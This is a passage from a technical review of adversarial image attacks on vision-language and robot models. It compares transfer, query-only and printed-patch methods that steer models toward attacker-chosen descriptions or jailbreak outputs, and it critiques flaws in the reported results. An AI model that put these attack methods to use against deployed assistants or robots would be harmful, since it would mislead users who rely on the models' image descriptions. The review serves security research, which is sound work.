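The attention map accounts for little of SAGA's advantage over M-Attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash. SAGA reached 49% with high-attention regions, 47% with random regions and 46% with low-attention regions, compared with 36% for M-Attack. Running the regions in reverse order also gave 49%. The rest of the advantage may come from the target, because SAGA matches the caption that the judge later uses, whereas M-Attack was designed to match a picture.

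The order did matter on the other three models tested. Reversing it cut success from 63% to 46% on Qwen3-VL 235B, from 44% to 32% on Llama 4 Maverick and from 41% to 33% on GPT-5 mini, all below M-Attack's level. Working from small regions to large ones may be more useful than knowing exactly which regions a model attends to. This would fit the finding that which regions matter varies so much from model to model.

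SAGA's advantage also shrinks when the attacker only wants wrong answers. On 100 questions about pictures, SAGA lowered the average accuracy of four models from 71% to 44%, while M-Attack lowered it to 47%.

### Quality scores and an impossible value

SAGA's images are closer to the originals than those of the other attacks on every measure Kwak and colleagues used. The table below shows the mean change converted to the 0–255 scale.

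| Attack | Mean change, levels | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 6.9 | 29.7 dB | 0.78 | 0.20 | 22.5 |
| M-Attack | 8.1 | 28.6 dB | 0.74 | 0.23 | 26.8 |
| FOA-Attack | 8.2 | 28.5 dB | 0.74 | 0.23 | 26.7 |
| AnyAttack | 13.5 | 25.0 dB | 0.67 | 0.34 | 27.5 |
| X-Transfer | 51.7 | 12.7 dB | 0.35 | 0.35 | 52.3 |

All five attacks supposedly had the same budget, but they used different amounts of it. SAGA's mean change is 43% of the permitted 16 levels and M-Attack's is 51%. A better search can therefore make an attack both fainter and more successful at the same ε. SAGA's perturbation is only slightly fainter than M-Attack's, by about one decibel of PSNR, and Kwak and colleagues did not ask human viewers whether they could see the difference.

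X-Transfer's scores cannot belong to images that stayed within the budget. Even if every value moved by the full 16 levels, the PSNR would be

20 · log₁₀(255/16) ≈ 24.0 dB

and any smaller change would raise it. The listed value of 12.7 dB is far below this floor, and the mean change of 51.7 levels is more than three times the largest change allowed. Kwak and colleagues list the numbers without comment.

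Either X-Transfer ran without the intended limit, or the scores compare images that differ in some other way, such as crop or colour scaling. Even a slight misalignment would produce large distances in a detailed picture. Kwak and colleagues reimplemented all the earlier attacks from their official code, so the error may have arisen during reimplementation. X-Transfer succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on every model they tested, but that result is weak evidence about the original method while the flaw remains unexplained.

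### VISTA

VISTA, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) presented in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, finds sensitive regions from a model's answers instead of its attention. The attacker covers one 32 × 32 pixel square of the picture at a time with grey and asks the model three questions. The first asks for a plain description, the second asks whether the target is present, and the third suggests that it is. The attacker adds the most noise to the squares that, when covered, change the answers most or make the model more likely to report the target.

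With 40 squares, this takes 121 queries per picture. In the Proxy version, the attacker sends them to an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never contacts the target. In the Victim version, the attacker sends them to the target itself, which costs 15 to 21 US cents per picture. Both versions compute the noise on eight surrogate encoders and cap it at 16/255.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
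|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 97% | 85% | 70% |

With 100 picture pairs, the differences on GPT-5 and Gemini could be due to chance, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge. The gain on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be explained by chance. When they removed the guidance from the answers, the success rate on Claude fell from 70% to 19%.

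The descriptions under VISTA match the target less closely than these rates suggest. On GPT-5, at least two of the target's three keywords appeared in 63% of the descriptions under M-Attack, but in only 35% under VISTA-Proxy and 39% under VISTA-Victim. On Claude, all three keywords appeared in 13% of the descriptions under VISTA-Victim.

VISTA-Proxy has the lowest published distortion of the attacks in its paper, with a PSNR of 30.2 dB. Its noise is stronger in the sensitive regions, but the perturbation is still global. The average distances imply that at least about three quarters of the pixel values changed.

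### Different judges, different rates

M-Attack succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash 31% of the time in Kwak and colleagues' test and 88% of the time in the M-Attack-V2 paper. Both tests used a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. They differed in their rules for success, their targets and the number of pairs.

| | SAGA | VISTA | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Caption | Picture | Picture |
| Judge | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol |
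| Score needed | Above 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pairs in main test | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The measured success rate depends heavily on the threshold. Kwak and colleagues instructed their judge to score two texts between 0.3 and 0.5 if they share a general theme but describe different things, and 0.5 or higher only if they have the same subject. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised their threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, VISTA-Victim's success rate fell from 97% to 69% on GPT-5, from 85% to 59% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 70% to 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 0.8, the rates were 28%, 29% and 7%, respectively.

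The lower threshold has some support from human judgments. Three people judged 300 of VISTA-Proxy's results without seeing the scores and counted 78% as successes, close to the automatic rule's 79%. But they were judging whether the description matched the intended meaning, and a description can do that while getting many details wrong.

A change of threshold cannot explain the whole gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Kwak and colleagues' test on four other models, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised M-Attack's average only from 39% to 58%. The choice of pairs accounts for some of the rest, since M-Attack's 88% fell to 72% on the 1,000 pairs used in the M-Attack-V2 paper. The choice of judge also affects the score. SAGA's 49% on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 36% with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, although SAGA stayed ahead of M-Attack and FOA-Attack with both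 of these judges.

Rates from different papers therefore cannot rank the attacks. Neither SAGA's paper nor VISTA's includes M-Attack-V2, and M-Attack-V2's includes neither of them.

### Results on newer commercial models

Of the three papers, M-Attack-V2 covers the newest commercial models. The table gives targeted success at 16/255 on 100 pairs, with the lenient threshold of 0.3. For the last column, the researchers added two surrogates that are not CLIP models, the small VLM InternVL3-1B and the image encoder DINOv2.

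| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 44% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 45% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 22% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 92% | 95% | 99% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the paper reports a 76% success rate for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna here but 58% in another comparison with apparently the same settings. On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 reached 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna, still well ahead of the earlier attacks.

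Newer models are not always harder to attack. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 96% to 100% of attempts on GPT-5 and far less often on the GPT-6 models, but its success rate on Anthropic's models rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge changed between these tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the rate fell for OpenAI's models and rose for Anthropic's.

Extra reasoning before answering hardly protects models from these attacks. Attack results on GPT-5 barely changed between low, medium and high reasoning effort. M-Attack-V2 steered OpenAI's o3 towards its target in 98% of cases, even though o3 can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. In some of these cases, o3 pointed out suspicious marks in the picture but still gave an answer close to the target. VISTA-Proxy succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 60% of the time with extended thinking and 64% without it.

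None of these papers covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The rates vary so much among a single company's models that the older results are a poor basis for predicting rates on these newer models.

### The cost of fainter noise

Keeping a perturbation hard to see reduces its effect much more when the attacker has no access to the target model. In the white-box tests on LLaVA, noise of 4/255 was usually enough to force an exact string. Noise of that size seldom works in a transfer attack, even though the attacker only needs a description with roughly the right meaning.

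| Attack and target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| M-Attack-V2, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| M-Attack-V2, Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| VISTA-Victim, GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| VISTA-Victim, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| VISTA-Victim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 70% |

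In every row, the attack success rate rises with the noise budget, but the range where it rises fastest differs between models. On Grok 4.7, halving the noise from 16/255 barely lowers the success rate. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same reduction makes the attack ineffective, and VISTA loses its advantage over M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The claim that fainter noise succeeds less often is therefore well supported for transfer attacks, at least within a single method.

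### Choosing the surrogates

The choice of surrogates can matter as much as the noise level. M-Attack-V2 ran its attack on pairs of encoders with the same cell size and tested three older commercial models.

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel cells | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel cells | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel cells | 79% | 59% | 70% |

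An attacker who tried only encoders with small cells would have concluded that Claude 3.7 was nearly immune. The encoders also differ in size and training, so cell size may not fully explain the result. But the researchers found more generally that transfer is hardest between encoders with different cell sizes, and their final set includes encoders with cells of 14, 16 and 32 pixels.

This may also explain part of VISTA's success on Claude Sonnet 4.6. VISTA gives surrogates more weight when their cells are close to 32 pixels wide. By its formula, an encoder with 14-pixel cells starts with about a quarter of the weight of one with 32-pixel cells. Removing the weighting lowered success on Claude from 70% to 56%, and removing the answer-based guidance lowered it further.

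A low success rate in one transfer test is weak evidence that a model is safe. The rate may be low only because the tester's surrogate models were unlike the target.

### Planting an instruction is harder

The successful attacks above all changed what the model reported seeing. Attacks meant to make a model the attacker cannot inspect carry out a planted command or output an exact string have transferred poorly. The hijacking images of Bailey and colleagues worked reliably on the models they were made for but had a 0% success rate on a model outside that set.

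Perturbations that make a model misidentify an object transfer better than those that force an exact output string, probably because models share representations of objects but not of exact strings. Encoders trained on similar captions all learn to recognise a giraffe, so an image that several surrogate models identify as a giraffe has a fair chance of being identified as one by another model. To force an exact string, the perturbation must exploit how one particular language model responds to certain image tokens, and another model may respond quite differently.

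Changing what an assistant reports seeing can still do damage if the assistant sorts pictures, checks them for forbidden material or describes them to a blind user. But the rates in this section do not measure the risk that a faint perturbation will take control of a commercial assistant. The tests of SAGA, VISTA and M-Attack-V2 used image descriptions, and SAGA's also used questions about the picture, but none included planted commands.

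### Do patches transfer?

None of the three attacks was tested as a patch. An attacker could run the same embedding search inside a mask, but the result would probably differ. A patch leaves the rest of the picture intact, so the hidden model still has evidence of what was there. A patch tuned to one grid of cells may also lose its effect when another model resizes the picture or uses cells of a different size.

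An attacker could instead fill the patch with a recognisable picture of the target, which requires no surrogate model. A test of patch transfer would therefore need to include a plain picture of the target as a control, to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of showing the model that picture.

The closest evidence so far is XSPA, which places a thin X across the picture. It transferred from a CLIP-type surrogate to older text-generating VLMs but could not steer BLIP-2 to a chosen object. XSPA is only partly a patch because its pixels are loosely capped. Patches have also transferred between some robot models, where the attacker needs the robot to fail rather than to describe a particular scene.

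## What if the attacker can only query the model?

An attacker with no gradients and no suitable surrogate can still send many altered pictures to the target and learn from its answers. This search gets harder with more adjustable pixel values, which could favour patches because they have fewer. However, a global perturbation can also have few adjustable values, for example if it repeats a small tile. The main experiment comparing the two kinds of perturbation favours patches, but its reported query counts are inconsistent with its own settings.

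### Finding a direction from answers alone

With white-box access, one backward pass gives the gradient for all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image. An attacker who can only query the model has to estimate that gradient. The attacker tests B small random changes to the image separately and checks whether each one moves the model's answer towards the goal. The attacker then flips the sign of the changes that moved the answer away from the goal and averages all B.

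The average is a poor guide when many values are free. Among n free values, a random direction of length 1 typically overlaps with the true gradient by only about 0.8/√n. If B such directions are at right angles to each other, their sum has a length of √B, of which about 0.8 · B/√n lies along the gradient. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

0.8 · √(B/n)

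Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, proved a more general version for image classifiers that return only a label. Let ρ be the length of the part of the gradient that lies inside the search space, divided by the gradient's full length. For small changes, the expected similarity is then

c · ρ · √(B/n)

where c is between 0.64 and 1. With 100 queries over the whole image, it is only about 0.02.

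A 7 × 7 grid divides the same image into 49 squares of 32 × 32 pixels, each with 3,072 values. The figures in the table come from the formula with c = 0.8 and measure how well the estimate matches the part of the gradient inside the search space.

| Search space | Free values | Similarity after 200 queries | Queries for a similarity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 150,528 | 0.03 | about 59,000 |
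| Four squares | 12,288 | 0.10 | about 4,800 |
| One square | 3,072 | 0.20 | about 1,200 |

However, confining the search to a square helps only if the square influences the answer more than its size would suggest, because a smaller search space also excludes most of the gradient. An average square holds 1/49 of the squared gradient, so its ρ is 1/7. Multiplying 0.20 by 1/7 gives 0.03, the same as for the whole image, so an average square gives the attacker no advantage for a step of a given length.

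A global perturbation can benefit in the same way. In three versions of their attack, Li and colleagues drew random changes on a coarse grid and enlarged them to the full picture, used only low spatial frequencies, or used patterns extracted from the gradients of other models. They report that a space with 9,408 free values, a sixteenth of the full number, could have a ρ of 0.5. By their formula, this doubles the similarity from 0.02 to 0.04, although they give 0.06. Four squares would have to contain about a third of the squared gradient, four times their share of the area, to do equally well.

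Some of the extra queries that come with more dimensions are unavoidable, at least for a simpler class of problems. In *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how to minimize convex functions of d variables. To get within a of the minimum value, a method with gradients needs on the order of 1/a² steps. They proved that a method with only function values needs at least about d/a² queries, up to a logarithmic factor, when a is at least 1/√d. This holds even if the values are exact and each query can depend on the earlier ones. The bound applies to the worst convex functions, whereas a VLM is not convex and may have a structure that the attacker can exploit. The result therefore supports the general trend but cannot predict how many queries an attack on a VLM needs.

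### Scoring a written answer

A VLM's written answer can tell the attacker more than a classifier's label. The attacker can run a text encoder on his own computer and measure how close the answer comes to the text he wants. With S for that similarity, Zhao and colleagues estimated the gradient from N random changes u₁ to u_N, scaled by a small number σ:

estimate = (1/(Nσ)) · Σ [ S(x + σuᵢ) − S(x) ] · uᵢ

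The attacker weights each change by how much it helps or harms the attack, which is more informative than a yes or no. But a written answer changes in jumps. If a slight change to the picture leaves the answer identical, the difference is zero and the query is wasted. If the model picks its words partly at random, the answer may change even when the perturbation has no effect. Zhao and colleagues started their search from a perturbation made on surrogate models rather than from scratch.

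If the model returns output probabilities, the attacker gets a smooth score instead. In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) used such scores to make global jailbreak perturbations for three VLMs from 2023. Their method compares two opposite random changes to the image at each step. They call this a "dimension-free approximation". The number of queries per step doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the accuracy of the gradient estimate does. By the formula above, a single random direction in a 224 × 224 image has a similarity of about 0.002 to the gradient.

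The attack still worked with a limit of 50,000 forward passes, which took between 10 and 30 hours on one GPU. On MiniGPT-4, its average success rate over four categories of harmful request was 60% at 16/255, compared with 63% for an earlier white-box attack and 36% for an unaltered picture. The query attack was further behind the white-box attack at 32/255, with 66% compared with 76%, but ahead at 64/255, with 80% compared with 74%. The test set had only 40 requests, so small differences mean little. The size of the search space evidently doesn't rule out global perturbations if the attacker can see probabilities and run tens of thousands of passes.

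Guan and colleagues say their attack needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but its objective uses the probability that the model assigns to chosen harmful texts. An ordinary chat service gives its users only the answer, without these probabilities.

### HardPatch

Ai and colleagues designed HardPatch, published in November 2026, for an attacker who sees only that answer. It divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid, blacks out one square at a time, and ranks the squares by how much this changes the meaning of the answer. It then replaces the most sensitive square with noise and refines the noise by trying random changes. If the answer is still too far from the target text, it moves on to the next square, altering at most four of the 49 squares, or about 8% of the picture.

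Ranking the squares makes the attack clearly more effective. On photographs from MS-COCO, a standard dataset, the average similarity between the answer and the target text "Unknown" rose from 0.66 with one altered square to 0.85 with four when the squares were ranked. With up to four squares in random order, it was only 0.70. This is consistent with the search-dimension argument, since confinement should help mainly when the chosen squares matter more than average. Ranking needs only one query per square.

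In a control experiment, Ai and colleagues blacked out the squares without adding any noise. Similarity to the target stayed below 0.48, so hiding part of the picture does not explain the result. They ran no control with random, unrefined noise, which would have separated the effect of the search from the effect of adding strange squares to the picture.

The main comparison with other attacks reads as follows:

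| Method | Access | Reported success | Reported queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | White-box | 0.91 | 10 |
| NES, a score-based method | Confidence scores | 0.72 | more than 1,000 |
| Global noise | Final answer only | 0.69 | 300 |
| HardPatch | Final answer only | 0.81 | 150 |

Ai and colleagues also report that global noise matched HardPatch only when they raised the noise budget from 16/255 to 64/255. Taken at face value, these results mean that a patch is more effective and takes less effort for an attacker who sees only the model's answers.

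### Do the numbers hold up?

The query counts in the table cannot be right if HardPatch ran with its stated settings. Ranking the squares takes 49 queries, and each refinement step tries 200 random changes, so a single step brings the total to at least 249. With four squares and 100 steps per square, the settings allow about 80,000 queries.

The figure of 150 may count refinement steps instead of queries. Ai and colleagues write elsewhere that global noise needs about twice as many "query steps". If 150 does count steps, HardPatch used around 30,000 queries and the global noise around 60,000, and the two-to-one ratio might still hold. The reported timings do not settle this, since one table gives 2.4 minutes for the attack and another gives 3 to 10 seconds.

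The success figures should be read with similar caution. Ai and colleagues define a targeted attack as successful only if the answer matches the target text exactly, but in their experiments they accept a similarity of 0.8. Their main results are average similarities, and the 0.81 in the comparison appears to be one too, rather than a success rate of 81%. Answers about unaltered MS-COCO photographs already had an average similarity of 0.45 to "Unknown", so the baseline is well above zero.

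The global-noise attack is also a weak baseline. Ai and colleagues adapted it from the method of Zhao and colleagues by removing the surrogate, which had provided a starting point that made the original search easier. Without it, the attack had to search for noise over the whole image, the largest possible search space, while HardPatch could first find the sensitive squares.

A separate table includes QEBA, which is a fairer comparison because it searches for a global perturbation in a smaller space. QEBA scored between 0.70 and 0.77, and HardPatch between 0.83 and 0.87. The table lists a budget of 8/255 for all methods, but HardPatch's six scores match, to three decimals, averages from another table that apparently used 16/255. Either halving the budget made no difference to HardPatch's scores, which is hard to believe, or the other methods had a smaller budget than HardPatch.

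HardPatch is also not the first patch attack to rely only on a VLM's answers, although Ai and colleagues claim it is. In 2024, *Pandora's Box*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues, used answers alone to make a universal patch that worked across many pictures and three tasks. The attack first tried random positions and patterns, kept the best combination, and then refined the pattern, with a total budget of 70,000 queries. Against LLaVA-1.5, average similarity rose from 0.74 for a 32-pixel patch to 0.84 for a 64-pixel one. In a 224 × 224 image, a 64-pixel patch would cover the same area as HardPatch's four squares.

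For the three models and two datasets that both papers cover, all 18 scores for unaltered pictures agree to three decimals. Liu and colleagues say they measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, while Ai and colleagues name CLIP. Two different encoders would not give identical scores, so either at least one paper must describe its measurements incorrectly or some of the scores must have been carried over.

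### Is the patch really less visible?

Ai and colleagues support their claim that patches are less visible than global noise with example images, but they report no image-quality scores. They also don't make clear what their budget of 16/255 limits, and the claim's plausibility depends on this.

The budget may limit how far each pixel in the four squares moves from its original value. If so, the squares would be faint. Even if every value in them moved by the full 16 levels, the PSNR would be 34.9 dB, compared with 24.0 dB for global noise of the same strength. But a global attack under the same limit could make the same changes and leave the other pixels alone. HardPatch's success would then show that the global search missed a good solution, not that global noise is inherently weaker.

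Alternatively, the budget may limit only the noise that replaces the original pixels. Several details favour this reading. Ai and colleagues write that they "substitute" the squares, and they describe the full attack in their control experiment as masking plus perturbation. The formula in *Pandora's Box* also deletes the pixels under the patch, and its budget limits only the starting pattern. If this reading is right, the four squares could be almost black and could differ from the original picture by far more than 16 levels.

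If the values inside the four squares change by a root-mean-square of 77 levels, as in the earlier patch example, the PSNR is 21.3 dB. That is worse than global noise at 16/255, but much better than the 12.0 dB of noise that moves every value by 64 levels, the budget at which global noise reportedly matches HardPatch. The visibility claim is therefore most convincing when the two attacks are equally effective, though it still depends on the weak global search. At an equal nominal budget, the four squares may well be more visible.

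### HardPatch under simple defences

Ai and colleagues also describe HardPatch as robust to defences, but the average scores fall below their own threshold of 0.8 in every test. Random rotation of the picture lowered average similarity on MS-COCO from 0.85 to 0.79. The other tests used ImageNet photographs and three models:

| Defence | Similarity to target text |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83–0.86 |
| Colour distortion | 0.77–0.79 |
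| Smoothing | 0.75–0.77 |
| JPEG compression | 0.75–0.76 |
| Patch diffusion | 0.71–0.73 |

Some attacks may have succeeded even where the average is below 0.8, and all these scores remain far above those of unaltered pictures. The table does not give the share of attempts that scored above the threshold, so it does not show how many attacks each defence stopped. The results on commercial models have the same problem, with averages of 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5.

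### MMAS: a global perturbation built from a tile

Global noise can be built from far fewer than 150,528 independent values. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) describes an attack called MMAS that repeats a 64 × 64 tile of texture until it covers the picture. The result is a universal global perturbation. If the attacker adjusts only the tile, there are 12,288 values to search, the same number as in HardPatch's four squares. Neither attack would then have the advantage of a smaller search dimension, even though HardPatch changes 8% of the picture and MMAS changes all of it.

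The method's description leaves some doubt about this count. Besides the tiling, Fang and colleagues give a formula that builds the perturbation from the clean image's textures, so the perturbation would differ between images. They also state the budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another.

MMAS reached average similarities between 0.85 and 0.90 on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, with "I am sorry" as the target text. These results reflect changes to both the image and the prompt. In a test on LLaVA, similarity was 0.87 with both changes, 0.69 with only the image perturbation, and 0.42 for clean inputs. Ai and colleagues also reported 0.69 for ordinary global noise, but they used different target texts and pictures, so little can be concluded from the match.

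Fang and colleagues say that their attacker sees neither gradients nor confidence scores, but their method, MMAS, optimizes the probability of the target text, which a hard-label attacker cannot observe. It also adds a vector to the prompt's internal representation, which a user who can only type text cannot do. MMAS is therefore closer to a score-based attack with partial access to the model's internals.

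The attack's query count and running time are also uncertain. Fang and colleagues give a budget of 70,000 queries and an average of 12 hours for each combination of model and dataset, but elsewhere in the paper they mention 100 iterations with ten samples each and six minutes of GPU time.

The main results table has a more serious problem. It covers twelve combinations of model and dataset, with four task scores for each. In nine of the twelve, every MMAS score is exactly 0.050 higher than the matching score for TA-UAP, an earlier universal attack. Separate measurements would almost never produce this pattern, and Fang and colleagues do not explain it. Until someone reproduces the experiment, the table is poor evidence that MMAS beats a patch or any other attack.

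### What the queries cost

Despite the very different perturbations, most of the stated budgets are in the tens of thousands:

| Attack | Perturbation | Feedback used | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Global | Output probabilities | 50,000 |
| MMAS | Global tile, plus a change to the prompt | Output probabilities | 70,000 |
| *Pandora's Box* | Universal patch | Written answers | 70,000 |
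| HardPatch | Up to four squares, made for each picture | Written answers | 150 reported, up to about 80,000 by its settings |

At the rate that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy paid for VISTA's queries, 150 queries would cost about 20 to 25 US cents, and 70,000 about 90 to 120 dollars. An attacker might pay the higher price once for a universal patch, but seldom for every new picture. Because HardPatch needs a new search for each picture, its true query count matters a great deal. Ai and colleagues also tried a universal version, which needed more queries and scored lower because the sensitive squares differ from picture to picture.

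A long search can also make the attack easier to detect. Liu and colleagues tested their patch against two defences that look for malicious queries, and reported success rates of 79% and 75%. An attacker can reduce the number of queries and the risk of detection by using queries only to find the sensitive regions, as VISTA does.

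## Which perturbations work on physical objects and screens?

Attackers mostly use patches against cameras and screens because they seldom control the whole image. A screenshot copies the attacker's pixels almost exactly, so a patch on a web page can be faint. A printed patch has to work despite the distortions from printing, changing light and the camera lens.

### Which pixels the attacker controls

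| Setting | Pixels the attacker controls | What changes before the model receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | All, exactly | Resizing, perhaps compression |
| Picture on a web page or desktop | Some, almost exactly | Position, neighbouring content, scaling |
| Printed object in front of a camera | Some, roughly | Angle, distance, light, colour, focus |
| Sticker on a camera lens | All, coarsely | Heavy blur |

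Most global attacks assume full control of the image, which an attacker has only when uploading a file. Someone who puts a poster in a room doesn't know how large it will appear in the camera's image.

A lens sticker affects the whole picture, but it is too close for the camera to focus on, so each dot on the sticker blurs into a large, soft blotch. The attacker can tint broad areas of every image but cannot set individual pixels, which leaves far fewer values to adjust than with ordinary global noise.

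### Why faint noise gets lost

Suppose someone adds noise of 8 levels to a picture, prints it and photographs the print. The printer builds colours from dots of ink and can't reproduce all of them, so differences of a few levels may already disappear on paper. The lens then blurs neighbouring pixels together, and shrinking the photograph to the model's input size averages them again. If the changes vary independently from pixel to pixel, averaging k of them reduces their typical size to

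8 / √k levels

A camera pixel that covers a 4 × 4 block of printed pixels keeps only about 2 levels of the perturbation, which sensor noise and JPEG compression can easily hide. The print also never lines up exactly with the model's grid of cells, so a pattern tuned to one alignment may have no effect.

A patch loses less than faint global noise when printed and photographed, because its values can differ from the original picture by 100 levels or more, and if its shapes are many pixels wide, averaging blurs only their edges. The attacker also needs to print only the patch, whereas global noise would require a print of the whole scene. None of the physical experiments described below tested faint global noise, so the case against it is based on how printers and cameras work rather than on measured failure rates.

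Fine detail is a problem for patches too. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked VLMs that process infrared images, which record heat rather than visible texture. They warn that optimizing pixels freely can produce isolated specks that improve the digital score but are unstable once the patch is made and captured by a camera. They therefore built their patch from smooth curves along the edges of a grid, and searched only over which cells to outline and how far each edge bends.

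### Training over random transformations

The usual way to make a patch last is to include the expected distortions in the search. With p for the patch and t for a random distortion of the scene that contains it, the attacker solves

```
minimise over p:    average over t of  L( model( t(x, p) ), target )
```

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker samples a few distortions at each step, renders the patch under each of them and averages the results. This favors details that help under most conditions, because those that help at only one angle or brightness tend to cancel out. Brown, Mané and colleagues already used EOT for their toaster sticker. Hu, Dong and colleagues bend the patch to imitate folds in clothing, then vary the angle, brightness and sensor noise of the finished picture.

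A pattern that has to work under many conditions usually needs more area or contrast. The moving patches in *Image Hijacks*, for example, had to cover about half the picture to make the model output an exact string. Training the pattern also does little to protect it against distortions the attacker did not expect.

### A printed patch against VLMs

Liu, Chen and Hu (2026) tested printed patches on four VLMs in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (AAAI). The attacker pastes a picture of an ordinary object, such as a cat or a dog, over part of the scene, then changes each of the picture's pixel values by at most 16 levels. This limits how far the patch can differ from the original picture, but it can still differ greatly from the part of the scene it covers.

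Two terms in the objective help the patch blend in by rewarding statistical similarity to the areas around it and a similar mix of coarse and fine detail. Another term trains the patch over changes in lighting, rotations of up to 30°, size changes of up to 15%, bending and camera movement. The attacker sees only the model's written answers and may send 10,000 queries.

For the physical test, Liu, Chen and Hu printed the patches, stuck them up in real scenes and took 100 photographs. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the target text. The short target was "I don't know", and the long one was a sentence about wanting to destroy the world.

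| Model | Short, digital | Short, printed | Long, digital | Long, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88% | 76% | 83% | 71% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 85% | 72% | 83% | 70% |
| Flamingo | 85% | 72% | 78% | 71% |
| BLIP-2 | 87% | 73% | 82% | 71% |

Printing lowered the attack's success rate by only 7 to 14 percentage points. All four models date from before 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

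The results are surprisingly good even for these models. An unaltered picture of a cat would not make a VLM write about destroying the world, so the added pattern must have survived printing, even though it changed no pixel value by more than 16 levels. Training over transformations may have made the pattern form coarse shapes that a camera can record. Liu, Chen and Hu do not give the distances or camera angles for their photographs, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was.

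The search method is another reason for doubt, because it scores each trial change only by whether the answer's similarity to the target exceeds 0.55. Until a trial exceeds that threshold, all trials get the same score, and averaging them gives no useful direction. The digital patch nevertheless did better than CroPA, a white-box attack with global noise, on all twelve combinations of model and dataset. An attacker who estimates gradients from answers would not normally beat one who can compute them. The patch's larger change to the image or poor settings for CroPA may explain the difference.

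Making the patch much larger raised the success rate only modestly. In the digital test on LLaVA-1.5, a 32-pixel patch succeeded 81% of the time and a 128-pixel patch 88%. In a 336 × 336 image, these patches would cover 0.9% and 14.5% of the picture.

### Patches in front of robots

Robots give the attacker an easier goal, because any failed task counts as a success. Xu and colleagues had suspected that their patch worked on OpenVLA partly by resembling a robot arm. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) optimized for this resemblance directly. Their objective weakens the real arm's features in the encoder's output and makes the patch's features resemble those of an arm. They argue that a robot model must locate its own arm before it can plan a movement, whatever form its actions take, so an attack on this step should transfer between models.

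They made a patch covering 5% of the camera image using one version of OpenVLA, then pasted it into the images of eleven other models. The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tasks such as picking up and placing household objects, with 500 attempts per model. These are the average failure rates:

| Models attacked | No patch | Random noise patch | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three other versions | 29% | 34% | 99.9% |
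| UniVLA, four versions | 5% | 7% | 74% |
| CronusVLA, four versions | 8% | 10% | 21% |

The attack averaged 62% across all eleven models, compared with 38% for the best earlier attack. However, most of the effect came from close relatives of the surrogate and from UniVLA. CronusVLA still completed about four in five tasks.

A second patch, made from real-world robot footage, raised the average failure rate in the simulator to 64%. The earlier attacks reached at most 21% in this test, less than the 23% from a plain picture of a robot arm. An attacker may therefore get some effect without optimisation.

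*One Patch, Many Policies*, published by Liu, Lin and colleagues in November 2026, simulates a physical patch more realistically. The patch is a 25 cm square sheet that lies on the table under an object the robot has to move. Two cameras, one on the robot's wrist, view it in perspective, and objects and the arm can cover it. The researchers optimised the patch with full access to FastWAM, a world action model, which learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. They then used the same patch on four other robot models, with 400 attempts each.

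| Robot model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 4.5% | 38% | 68% |
| LaWAM | 1% | 8% | 63% |
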